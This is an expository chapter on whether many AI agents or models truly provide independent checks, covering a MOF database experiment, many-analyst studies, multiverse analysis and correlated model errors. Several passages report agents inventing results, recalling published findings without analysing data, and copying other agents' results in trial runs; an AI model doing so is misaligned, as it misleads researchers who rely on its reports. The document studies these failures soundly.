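The checks worked as designed, since an agent that reruns its calculation can discover that it used the wrong setting, lost a file or got a lucky result from the random numbers. But the missing ions were an error in the input file, which gives about 207 every time, whether or not it describes a real crystal. A rerun therefore fails Schupbach's test. One agent repeated its simulation with new random numbers, got almost exactly the same capacity and passed every audit.

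One of the seven checks covered whether structures were sound, but it stopped none of the agents that chose the entry. The audit that caught the problem tested more specifically whether the charges in the file added up to zero. Kim concludes that a useful check has to test whether the object under study is valid as well as whether the calculation can be repeated. Because fifteen of the sixteen agents made the same choice, the groups could hardly differ, so the experiment cannot show that enforced checks never improve conclusions.

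More copies would not have helped either. Kim considers a team of three agents drawn at random from the sixteen. There is a 98% chance that at least one of them reported the best valid material, and it is certain that at least two chose the faulty one. The chance that at least two reported the valid material is 79%, so a team that voted would still have more reason to trust the wrong answer.

### Two failures

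The agents agreed on BSF-71 because someone's software deleted the ions and the agents then accepted the resulting structure. Kim emphasizes the first failure, correctly pointing out that neither the model nor the simulator miscalculated anything. But the agents could have caught the error. They had the file, their instructions included a rule about balanced charges, and missing ions were a known problem in databases of this kind. Counting the charges takes a few lines of arithmetic, and one agent had already done most of it.

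Like Claude, human researchers have trusted faulty structure files. *Alarming structural error rates in MOF databases used in data driven workflows* (2024) found that more than 40% of the structures were faulty in most of the fourteen databases it examined. The same researchers also rechecked the top candidates from eight earlier screening studies, in which people had relied on such files, and found that 52% were chemically invalid, as Chung and Lah report.

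The agents' different strategies protected them against another kind of mistake. An agent that starts in an unpromising part of the database may never reach the best material, but an agent with a different strategy still can, which is why the pooled list of valid materials was so good. However, no strategy could restore ions missing from the file. Kim therefore recommends reporting separately how varied the agents' routes were, how stable their conclusions were, and how independent their data and methods were. In this experiment, the routes varied widely and the conclusions were very stable, but all the agents used the same data and simulation.

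### How far the result reaches

The experiment involved one model, one task and one database, and a single bad entry decided the outcome. The result of fifteen out of sixteen is therefore weak evidence of how often AI agents will go wrong in other research. No one can repeat the experiment exactly, because the records identify the model only as "claude-opus-5" and Anthropic may have changed the version behind that name. Kim alone sorted the agents into the four strategies, after reading their reports.

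In some ways the conditions were harder than in a real laboratory. The agents had no standard materials-science software and could not install any. They also had no human supervisor, who might have questioned a crystal made of loose sheets with so much empty space between them. But methane storage results are easy to check, because the simulations need little computing power and the range of credible values is well known. Kim expects that harder fields may expose other failures.

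The agents' isolation was imperfect because it relied on instructions and later inspection instead of a technical barrier. A fault once put one agent's files into the workspaces of two others, but both noticed and set the files aside. Of the other fourteen agents, thirteen chose the incomplete entry, so the leak does not explain the agreement.

### A second model or a second database

Kim suggests repeating the experiment with a different model. With the same database, this would mainly test the second failure, by showing whether another model is more likely to notice the missing ions. If the new model chose the same entry, the case for the material would be almost no stronger, because that entry would still have the highest score. A rejection would be far more informative if the model gave a reason others could check, since one agent that counted the charges correctly would outweigh fifteen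 that had not. It is far from certain that a different model would notice the problem. Zhang, Felix and colleagues (2026) found in *CompMat-Bench* that agents built on different developers' models also failed to recognize anomalies in their own results.

A second database would test for the first failure only if its makers had prepared the crystals differently. Most MOF databases draw on the same source, the Cambridge Structural Database, so an error in an original X-ray measurement could appear in all of them. BSF-71 lost its ions later, during preparation, so a database prepared another way might have kept them. *MOSAEC-DB* (Gibaldi, Kapeliukha and colleagues, 2025) describes one candidate, built from the same source. Its software takes electric charge into account when removing material from the crystals, and it rejects crystals in which the metal atoms would need an implausible charge.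 Without its ions, BSF-71 would appear to contain uncharged copper, which the software ought to flag.

Even this database could mislead a careless agent. It includes more than 17,000 frameworks whose files omit the balancing ions, leaving a net charge that is given in the file name. If BSF-71 is among them, its file name would show what was missing, but the simulation would not use it and would still fill the same false pores with methane. Gibaldi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can miss lost ions around copper when the remaining charge looks plausible.

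The most direct test of an entry is to compare it with the paper that first described the crystal. *LitMOF* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) describes a team of AI agents that Kim's own group had already built to do this. One agent reads the original paper, another works out which atoms the crystal should contain, and a third corrects the file to match. The agents repaired 9,277 entries that the makers of the CoRE database had set aside as unfit for simulation. In a trial search for materials that capture carbon dioxide from air, uncorrected files pushed some materials too high in the ranking and hid some good ones.

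Kim deliberately kept the faulty entries in the methane experiment. A month later, Kim searched the CoRE database for crystals in which hydrogen behaves unusually at low temperatures (*Phenomenon-first problem formulation with language models in metal-organic frameworks*, 2026). That search covered 12,093 entries, exactly the number left after removing the 406 flagged ones.

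## One hundred and fifty AI analysts and one dataset

Kim's question had a right answer, because one valid entry in the database stored more methane than the others. Many questions about data are less definite. An analyst checking whether trading in a fund has grown, for example, must choose whether to count shares or dollars, and either is reasonable. A choice between two or more defensible options is called a fork. Analysts who choose different options at a fork can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. If they all choose the same option, they will probably agree, but they will not have learned whether the result depends on that choice.

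### Three experiments with human analysts

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 soccer players and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. The records listed only each player's club at the time of data collection, and many players had moved since their earlier red cards. Some teams controlled for club and league anyway, which may be why some of them found no significant effect. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the variation in results.

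The disagreement was milder than the range suggests. Twenty-seven of the 29 estimates were above 1, and the largest was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 79. Many readers still took the study as a verdict on social science. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) responded by reanalyzing the data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Of 1,253 estimates, about a quarter were significantly negative (as the hypothesis predicts), 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The organizers cataloged 107 common decisions in the analyses, but these and the researchers' characteristics left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates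 unexplained.

Some of that variation may have come from teams answering different questions. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) pointed out that the teams could choose between measures of immigration and among six measures of policy support, on subjects from pensions to housing, so between them they tested several hypotheses. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

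Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) call this kind of variation nonstandard error. It measures how much an estimate would vary if different researchers analyzed the same sample, whereas standard error measures how much it would vary if the researchers had drawn a different sample. In their study, *Nonstandard Errors*, 164 teams tested six hypotheses about the quality of a financial market. The nonstandard errors were about as large as the standard errors, though the teams had expected them to be smaller.

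### The same experiment with agents

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated this last design with AI agents. The human version involved 343 researchers and took about 27 years of working time. The first stage of the AI version used 150 agents, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. All three stages took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. Every agent received the same ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index, about 7 billion rows of data. Each had to determine how six properties of the market had changed between 2015 and 2024, choosing its own measure for each property. The agents worked in sealed containers because, in trial runs without them, agents had found and copied one another's results.

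The table gives the median estimate for each property and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates. The last two columns show which fork best accounts for the disagreement and how much of the variance it explains.

| Property | Median, % a year | Interquartile range | Main fork | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
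| Quoted bid-ask spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realized bid-ask spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

For four of the six properties, the interquartile range was more than three times the median agent's standard error. A reader of a single report would have greatly overestimated how well the agents knew the answer.

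### Shares or dollars

The largest disagreement came from how agents measured trading volume. Agents that measured it in dollars found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6%. SPY's share price rose over the decade, so people could trade fewer shares and still move more money. Within each group the estimates hardly differed, with interquartile ranges of 0.25 points or less. All 150 estimates were statistically significant.

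The interquartile range of 10.69 points depends heavily on how many agents were in each group. Sixty of the 150 counted shares, so when the estimates are sorted from lowest to highest, the one a quarter of the way up comes from a share counter and the one three quarters of the way up comes from a dollar counter. The range is the distance between them, or about 6.1 + 4.6 = 10.7 points. If only 35 agents had counted shares, both of these estimates would have come from dollar counters and the range would probably have been a fraction of a point, even though the two groups' answers would have been just as far apart.

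The fork over market efficiency is less obvious. In an efficient market, past price changes do not help predict the next one, so the correlation between successive changes, called autocorrelation, should be zero. If it moves from −0.10 to −0.05, the market has become more efficient, but an analyst who tracks the signed value will report a rise and one who tracks the absolute value will report a fall. Among the agents that used autocorrelation, this choice moved the median estimate from −0.6% a year for signed values to +1.6% for absolute ones.

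### An approach that no agent tried

All 150 agents estimated the yearly change by fitting a trend line with ordinary least squares regression. In the human study, 58% of the teams had used relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao caution that their instructions may be partly responsible. The instruction sheet asked for an average change per year in percentage points and a test against no change, which suggests a trend line. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of this agreement came from the models and how much from the prompt. Either way, the agents' agreement was not evidence that a trend line was the better method. The human teams that used relative changes had also disagreed widely, so the agents may have looked more consistent than people partly because none of them used that approach.

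The two Claude models also tended to choose different measures. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose the variance ratio, which compares price movements over long and short intervals. An experiment using Opus alone would not have shown that the choice between these measures mattered.

Agents sometimes explore as widely as people. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and ran each 20 times. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, about three times as many as 20 of the human teams. Codex produced 359, about as many as the humans. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents matched or exceeded human diversity. That is fair for Claude Code, whose analyses differed from one another about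 as much as the human ones did, but Codex's analyses were considerably more alike.

Even Claude Code varied less than people in its choice of countries. Half of its runs included an analysis of the 13 countries from a well-known earlier study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, while only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's did. The two agents' analyses were more similar to each other than to the human teams' analyses, even though the agents came from different developers.

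### Peer review, then imitation

In the second stage of the market experiment, two AI reviewers, one on each Claude model, rated every report and criticized its methods. The agents then revised their work. 42% of them changed a measure, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. The revisions had no common direction, with 28% of the estimates across the six hypotheses moving toward the median and 36% moving away from it.

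In the third stage, the agents read the five highest-rated reports and revised again. This time, the interquartile range fell by 80–99% within groups that were converging on the same measure. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top reports used.

Copying well-rated work can be reasonable, and for market efficiency the switch may have been an improvement. But the volume results make it hard to believe that the agents were generally moving toward better methods. Of the agents that measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that measured it in shares switched to dollars. If one measure was better, most of the agents that started with it abandoned it. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches and describe the result as agreement "on whom to copy rather than on what is correct".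 Because agents switched in both directions, they remained divided over how to measure volume. The fall of 80–99% applies within groups that used the same measure, and the range across all agents rose for some hypotheses.

The top reports were not chosen independently either. The reviewers ran on the same two models as the analysts, so a preference built into those models could have earned a report high ratings, and the other agents could then have adopted that preference as a mark of quality.

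Menkveld and colleagues report that human teams converged more as they went through rounds of review. But those teams, too, had read the five best-rated papers, so imitation may explain part of their convergence.

### When a habit looks like precision

Gao and Xiao also gave the first-stage task to 35 agents running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. The two developers' agents agreed where the question left little room for choice. Both groups had a median of −6.2% a year for the quoted bid-ask spread, and their medians for volatility were 2.9% and 3.1%. This is decent evidence that neither group got the calculation wrong, although an error in the trading records would have affected both.

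On trading volume, the interquartile range fell from 10.7 points to 1.7 because almost all the Codex agents (34 of 35) counted shares. The smaller range does not mean that the Codex agents were more precise. Their estimates varied more than those of the Claude agents that also counted shares, which had a range of no more than 0.25.

The one Codex agent that counted dollars found growth of 5.8% a year, close to the Claude agents' 6.1%. Among 35 Codex reports, its report would look like a mistake and a reader might well discard it, even though it was the only one that showed how much the answer depended on the measure.

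### Telling the analysts what to find

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave their agents less freedom by specifying in advance the exact quantity each had to estimate. This answers Engzell's objection to the immigration study. They used the soccer records, an experiment on how AI assistance affects programmers' speed, and survey data on whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Two Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models analyzed each dataset under five prompts, for a total of 4,946 runs.

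An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and passed 3,303. The audit was necessary because in trial runs some agents had invented their results, and others had recalled the published findings about soccer instead of analyzing the data. Even among the runs that passed, the estimates for television news ranged from negative to positive, so differences in the question cannot explain all such disagreement.

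The prompts ranged from a statement that the hypothesis was probably false to an instruction to maximize the evidence for it by any means. From the first extreme to the second, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 percentage points for television news and by 66 for the programming experiment. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference. The model mattered too, mainly for the soccer and programming data, where different models given the same prompt often reached different conclusions.

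The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the most aggressive prompt and 23% under the neutral one. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models it was checking, so it could have overlooked some errors for the same reason the analysts made them.

A prompt can also change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. With a neutral prompt, 18 of the 20 Claude Code runs in the immigration study found no support for the hypothesis. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agent to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis, 18 of 20 runs declared support, although the distribution of estimates was nearly the same. Most of these runs had not committed to a clear standard of proof beforehand, so they could interpret the estimates as the prompt suggested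 without lowering a stated standard. The prompt affected Codex less, and the number of its runs declaring support rose only from three to five. When the prompt instead gave the agents a strong belief that the hypothesis was true, neither agent's conclusions shifted by more than chance could explain.

### Running the forks on purpose

AI agents can also show how much a published result depends on choices the paper doesn't report. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the soccer study and let them fill in the rest. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unwritten choices had little effect on the result.

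Gao and Xiao extend this with a procedure they call agentic multiverse analysis. The 150 agents spent much of their effort rediscovering the same few forks, so the new procedure has one agent list them directly. It works through a published paper in five main steps.

1. An agent reproduces the paper's main result from the authors' data and code.
2. A second agent lists every analytical choice it can find, without judging any of them. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
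3. A third agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and decides how to test for statistical significance before anyone has seen a new estimate.
4. A fourth agent writes a program that runs the valid combinations of the most important choices, usually 100 to 250 of them.
5. A fifth agent checks the program and can send it back for repair.

Two further agents compare the results with what the authors wrote and assemble a report. No agent checks its own work. The reviews caught five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy, and the agents then dealt with all five. An assessment took about three hours of agent time and cost $56 at the median.

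Gao and Xiao applied the procedure to ten papers from a leading management journal, which they do not name, and obtained 1,755 estimates. They count a conclusion as surviving in a version of the analysis if the effect has the same direction as in the published paper and is significant at the 5% level. The table shows five of the ten papers.

| Paper | Versions with the published direction | Versions in which the conclusion survives | Main finding |
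|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is about half the published size |
| C | 95% | 3% | Significance depends on what counts as a separate observation |
| E | 22% | 0% | The published effect comes from faulty comparisons |
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | The result holds up well |
| J | 93% | 47% | Most surviving versions find an effect before its supposed cause |

Paper C made much the same mistake as the program that counted 32 reports on one memo as 32 pieces of evidence. It studied a measure introduced area by area, but its significance test treated units within an area as largely independent. When the agents counted by area, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The effect still had the same direction in nearly every version of the analysis.

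In Paper J, the conclusion held in 91 of 192 versions, but 90 of those 91 also showed an effect before the event that was supposed to have caused it. These results probably all reflected some other difference between the groups. A result can survive many changes of method if none of them removes the source of the error.

The survival rate is not the probability that a conclusion is true, because all the versions of an analysis use the same data, and many differ only slightly, yet each counts once. The 216 positive results for Paper A are therefore not 216 independent confirmations, although they do show that the direction of its result did not depend on any one of the choices tested. A low rate can also mean that the data are too sparse to detect a real effect. The list of choices that change the answer is more useful than the rate, and the papers often did not discuss those choices. Five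 of the ten papers explicitly claimed robustness that their own data did not support. The ten were not a random sample, so this does not show how common the problem is in the journal.

### Forks that nobody proposes

The procedure can test only the choices on its list, and the list depends on the model that writes it. Gao and Xiao repeated all ten assessments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached the same overall verdict as Claude on six papers. On three others, the two models chose different significance tests. For one of these, Paper H, the survival rate was 0% with Claude's choice and 38% with GPT's, and a third model agreed with GPT's choice.

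Claude and GPT disagreed over Paper I because only Claude proposed correcting for an earlier trend. The groups that the paper compared had already been drifting apart before the change it studied. The paper's conclusion survived in 10% of Claude's versions and 46% of GPT's. GPT's results alone would not have revealed the omission because, as Gao and Xiao point out, a specification that no agent proposed has no effect on the results.

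They recommend combining the lists from several models, which would have added the correction to GPT's analysis of Paper I. Combining lists would not help with forks that every model overlooks. Human analysts may be the better source for those, as they were for the relative changes that none of the 150 agents tried.

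## Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

If every copy of one model overlooks the same decision point, adding models from other developers helps only to the extent that those models make different mistakes. Software engineers tested the same idea with human programmers forty years ago.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defense

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two or more should fail on the same input about three times in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

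Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

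Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Recruiting from two universities did not prevent this, since each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analyzed involved programs from both. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if that point is at an end of the line and 180° if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. The mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those.

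Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder for everyone. Suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, and that each program fails on half of the hard inputs and none of the others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Independence predicts that two programs fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often. In general, if θ is the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input, then

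P(two programs both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ,

where the mean and variance are over all inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programmers who have never met and have nothing in common will therefore still fail together too often.

Testing may also have contributed. Compilers and acceptance tests tend to catch individual slips, so the faults that remain may be mostly subtle mistakes that many people make. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was the cause, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

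### The same program, written by agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI agents the original specification. They combined 23 models with five agent systems and had each combination write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

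Most of the shared failures came from a geometry mistake. The program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a circle whose diameter is the longest side is smaller and still contains the third point. Agents from several developers made this mistake in all three programming languages. In 121 pairs of programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs came from different agent systems.

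Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that followed the majority. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the total, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting was good at suppressing that program's mistakes, which other programs mostly didn't share, but it couldn't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs made it.

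### Giving the same wrong answer

Two programs that fail on the same input may still give different wrong outputs, and a voting system could detect the disagreement. A question's difficulty alone would explain why two models both get it wrong, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

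| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Change if both models come from one company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both are more accurate than average (by one standard deviation) | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row combines three coefficients from Kim and colleagues' regression. On Helm, the models' accuracy mattered much more than whether they had the same developer. Two strong models from rival companies would typically share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company.

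Different companies may offer the same underlying model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no announced connection between them.

The random baseline is too low, because the writers of multiple-choice questions include wrong options that they expect people to choose. Some of the excess agreement therefore reflects the questions, and a group of students might show it too. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the effect of accuracy. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Those questions could account for only 5% of a weak model's 400 recorded errors, but 40% of a strong model's 50. Two strong models that answered them correctly would then seem to share many mistakes.

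Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the opposite pattern when twelve models wrote programs to solve 224 contest problems. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The weaker models repeatedly made the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided these mistakes. On multiple-choice questions, a weak model may often be guessing, which would scatter its wrong answers. Whether better models make more similar errors may therefore depend on the kind of task.

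### What a vote adds

The recent paper *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested voting among 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper concludes that the models collectively have the answers but voting cannot recover them.

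The 98.4% figure does not support that conclusion. If 15 models picked options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The paper's statement that voting "does not help" is also too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average. Voting would help someone who did not know which model was best, though the results on this benchmark had already shown that.

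Kohli's nine judges showed the same pattern when classifying pairs of sentences. On the main dataset, the majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single judge scored 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates scored about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and simulated panels, even with access to the correct answers.

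Forecasts seem to show even stronger dependence between models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some of the events dated back to 2019, so the models might have read about the outcomes in training. When Spiro excluded the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% sure, the average correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.78. That filter would miss questions where only one model had seen the outcome, or where seeing it had made the models only somewhat more confident.

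A more serious problem is how Spiro defined an error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every forecaster's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people each toss a coin to decide whether to say 40% or 60%, on questions where half the answers are yes. Both will be too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no, and their errors will have a correlation of 0.96. A better test would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research and may not be comparable.

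All three models shared one clear bias, overestimating how often the answer would be yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### The hypothesis hivemind

All these tests have correct answers. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, looked at how much models differ when they propose new research. Their "hypothesis hivemind" experiment used 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and 102 papers on materials science and biology. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out which hypothesis the researchers were testing. In the other, they read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis to extend it. Each model did each task ten times per paper, producing 24,480 hypotheses in total.

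Bisht and colleagues compared hypotheses using an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. The table shows the average similarity for the newly proposed hypotheses.

| Hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
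|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Different developers, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Switching developers therefore made a fairly small difference. When models recovered the original hypothesis, a case where agreement is desirable, the similarity between models from different developers was 0.77 for materials science and 0.81 for biology.

Bisht and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. Ten materials hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. In biology, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5 and 7.4 in the two fields, so a score of 10 was not a realistic target.

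Semantic similarity scores can miss much of what matters to a scientist. "Adding fluorine will raise the conductivity" and "adding fluorine will lower the conductivity" share nearly all their words and would probably score as similar, although an experiment could support only one of them. Two hypotheses can also name the same materials and effect but propose different mechanisms. The scores don't measure whether the hypotheses are true or worth testing. The experiment also had no human group for comparison, and ten specialists who had just read the same paper might propose similar hypotheses too.

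The result is still a warning about relying on several models for variety, since ideas that none of them proposes will go untested.

### Why the mistakes might coincide

At least five explanations are plausible, and each suggests a different experiment.

| Explanation | An experiment that could isolate it |
|---|---|
| Some questions are hard for everyone | Compare models' errors on questions of equal difficulty |
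| Developers train on much the same texts | Train similar models on texts that do not overlap |
| Preference training pushes models toward the same answers | Test each model before and after this training |
| One model has learned from another's output | Train copies of a model on output from different teachers |
| The answer key is wrong | Have experts recheck questions on which models agree against the key |

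Kohli comes closest to testing whether difficulty explains the gap between the actual panel and the independent one. Grouping the questions by how much human annotators disagreed about them explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with finer groups. This measure misses questions that are easy for people but hard for models. The formula that gave the nine models 2.2 effective votes gave human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8, so the models seem to be more alike than people. But the annotators' majority defined the correct answers, so most of them could never be counted as wrong together.

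Shared training data probably play a large part in the mistakes models share, since developers all use large portions of the public internet. The Colombian results fit this explanation. The models grouped by ability more than by developer, and Claude Opus answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet. But models of similar ability could also group this way without any shared text, because they tend to get the same questions right.

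Preference training adjusts a model toward the answers that human raters like. Bisht and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it reduces the variety of a model's output, and they suspect that it pushes hypotheses toward the consensus of a field. They also mention distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. In one experiment they cite, a student model picked up its teacher's biases from lists of numbers alone. Both effects are real, but the hivemind experiment compared only finished models, so it cannot show how much either contributed.

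Some test questions are faulty. In the Colombian test, one of the ten hardest questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and two asked about a document the models had not received. Too few such questions turned up to account for most of the shared errors on that test. Faulty questions cause a larger share of the errors of very accurate models, because those models make few others.

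The contest programs show that finding the cause of errors can require reading the work itself. For one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but when Nogueira and colleagues read the code, they found that most of the programs had the same flaw. The task was to decide whether values on a grid could be connected, and these programs checked totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of where the values were.

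### When a mixed panel helps

Mixing developers helped in the programming test. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much a vote among five programs would improve reliability if failures were independent, then measured how much of that improvement actually occurred. Groups of programs from different models achieved 44% of it, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. The least similar pair of models achieved 69%. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the new prompt asked for unconventional solutions. However, no mixed group beat the best single model.

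A panel can have less correlated errors and still be no safer, because its members' accuracy matters too. If two models each accept a fraction *p* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two models each have an error rate of *p* = 0.2 and the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing *p* to 0.15 lowers it to 6.8%. Replacing a model with a less accurate one from another developer can therefore make it more likely that both are wrong, even if their errors are less correlated.

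*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but changed little how often both accepted a false claim. The study tested 15 openly available models using probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The correlation of errors was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. Pairs within a family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs across families. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

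Agreement is still informative on many tasks, even when errors are correlated. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items where they were unanimous, but when they split, their majority was right only about 63% of the time. All 15 models were right on 95 of the Colombian questions and all were wrong on five, so an answer they all gave was correct at least 95% of the time. A user could sensibly accept unanimous answers and use the time saved to check the others.

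Agreement between models is more reliable on some tasks than on others. When Gorbett and colleagues compared models' written answers, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Someone who plans to rely on agreement needs to measure its accuracy on similar questions first.

### From single answers to long investigations

Most of this evidence comes from question answering. The leaderboard, legal, forecasting and sentence tests required a single short answer to each question, and the probes classified single claims. The hivemind models proposed each hypothesis in one response, without searching for data or testing anything. The contest programs also came from single prompts. Only Ron and colleagues used agents that could run and revise their work, and their study covered one small program from a specification more than forty years old.

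The correlations measured on short answers may therefore not hold for investigations that last days. In a longer investigation, an agent may catch a mistake that it would have left in a short answer, and models from different developers may make different analytical choices, as many of the Claude and Codex agents did about trading volume.

Sharing results may make common errors harder to remove. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave 12 models suggested answers that appeared to come from tools or users, on tasks that included genetics and physics. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer that they already considered probable. So two agents that tend to make the same mistake are poor checks on each other, since the error looks plausible to both. Asking an agent to verify the answer may not be enough. In some logic problems, models that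 had correctly rejected a suggestion when asked to check it still used it at least 93% of the time.

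## Neural networks that learn mechanics: agreement on an explanation

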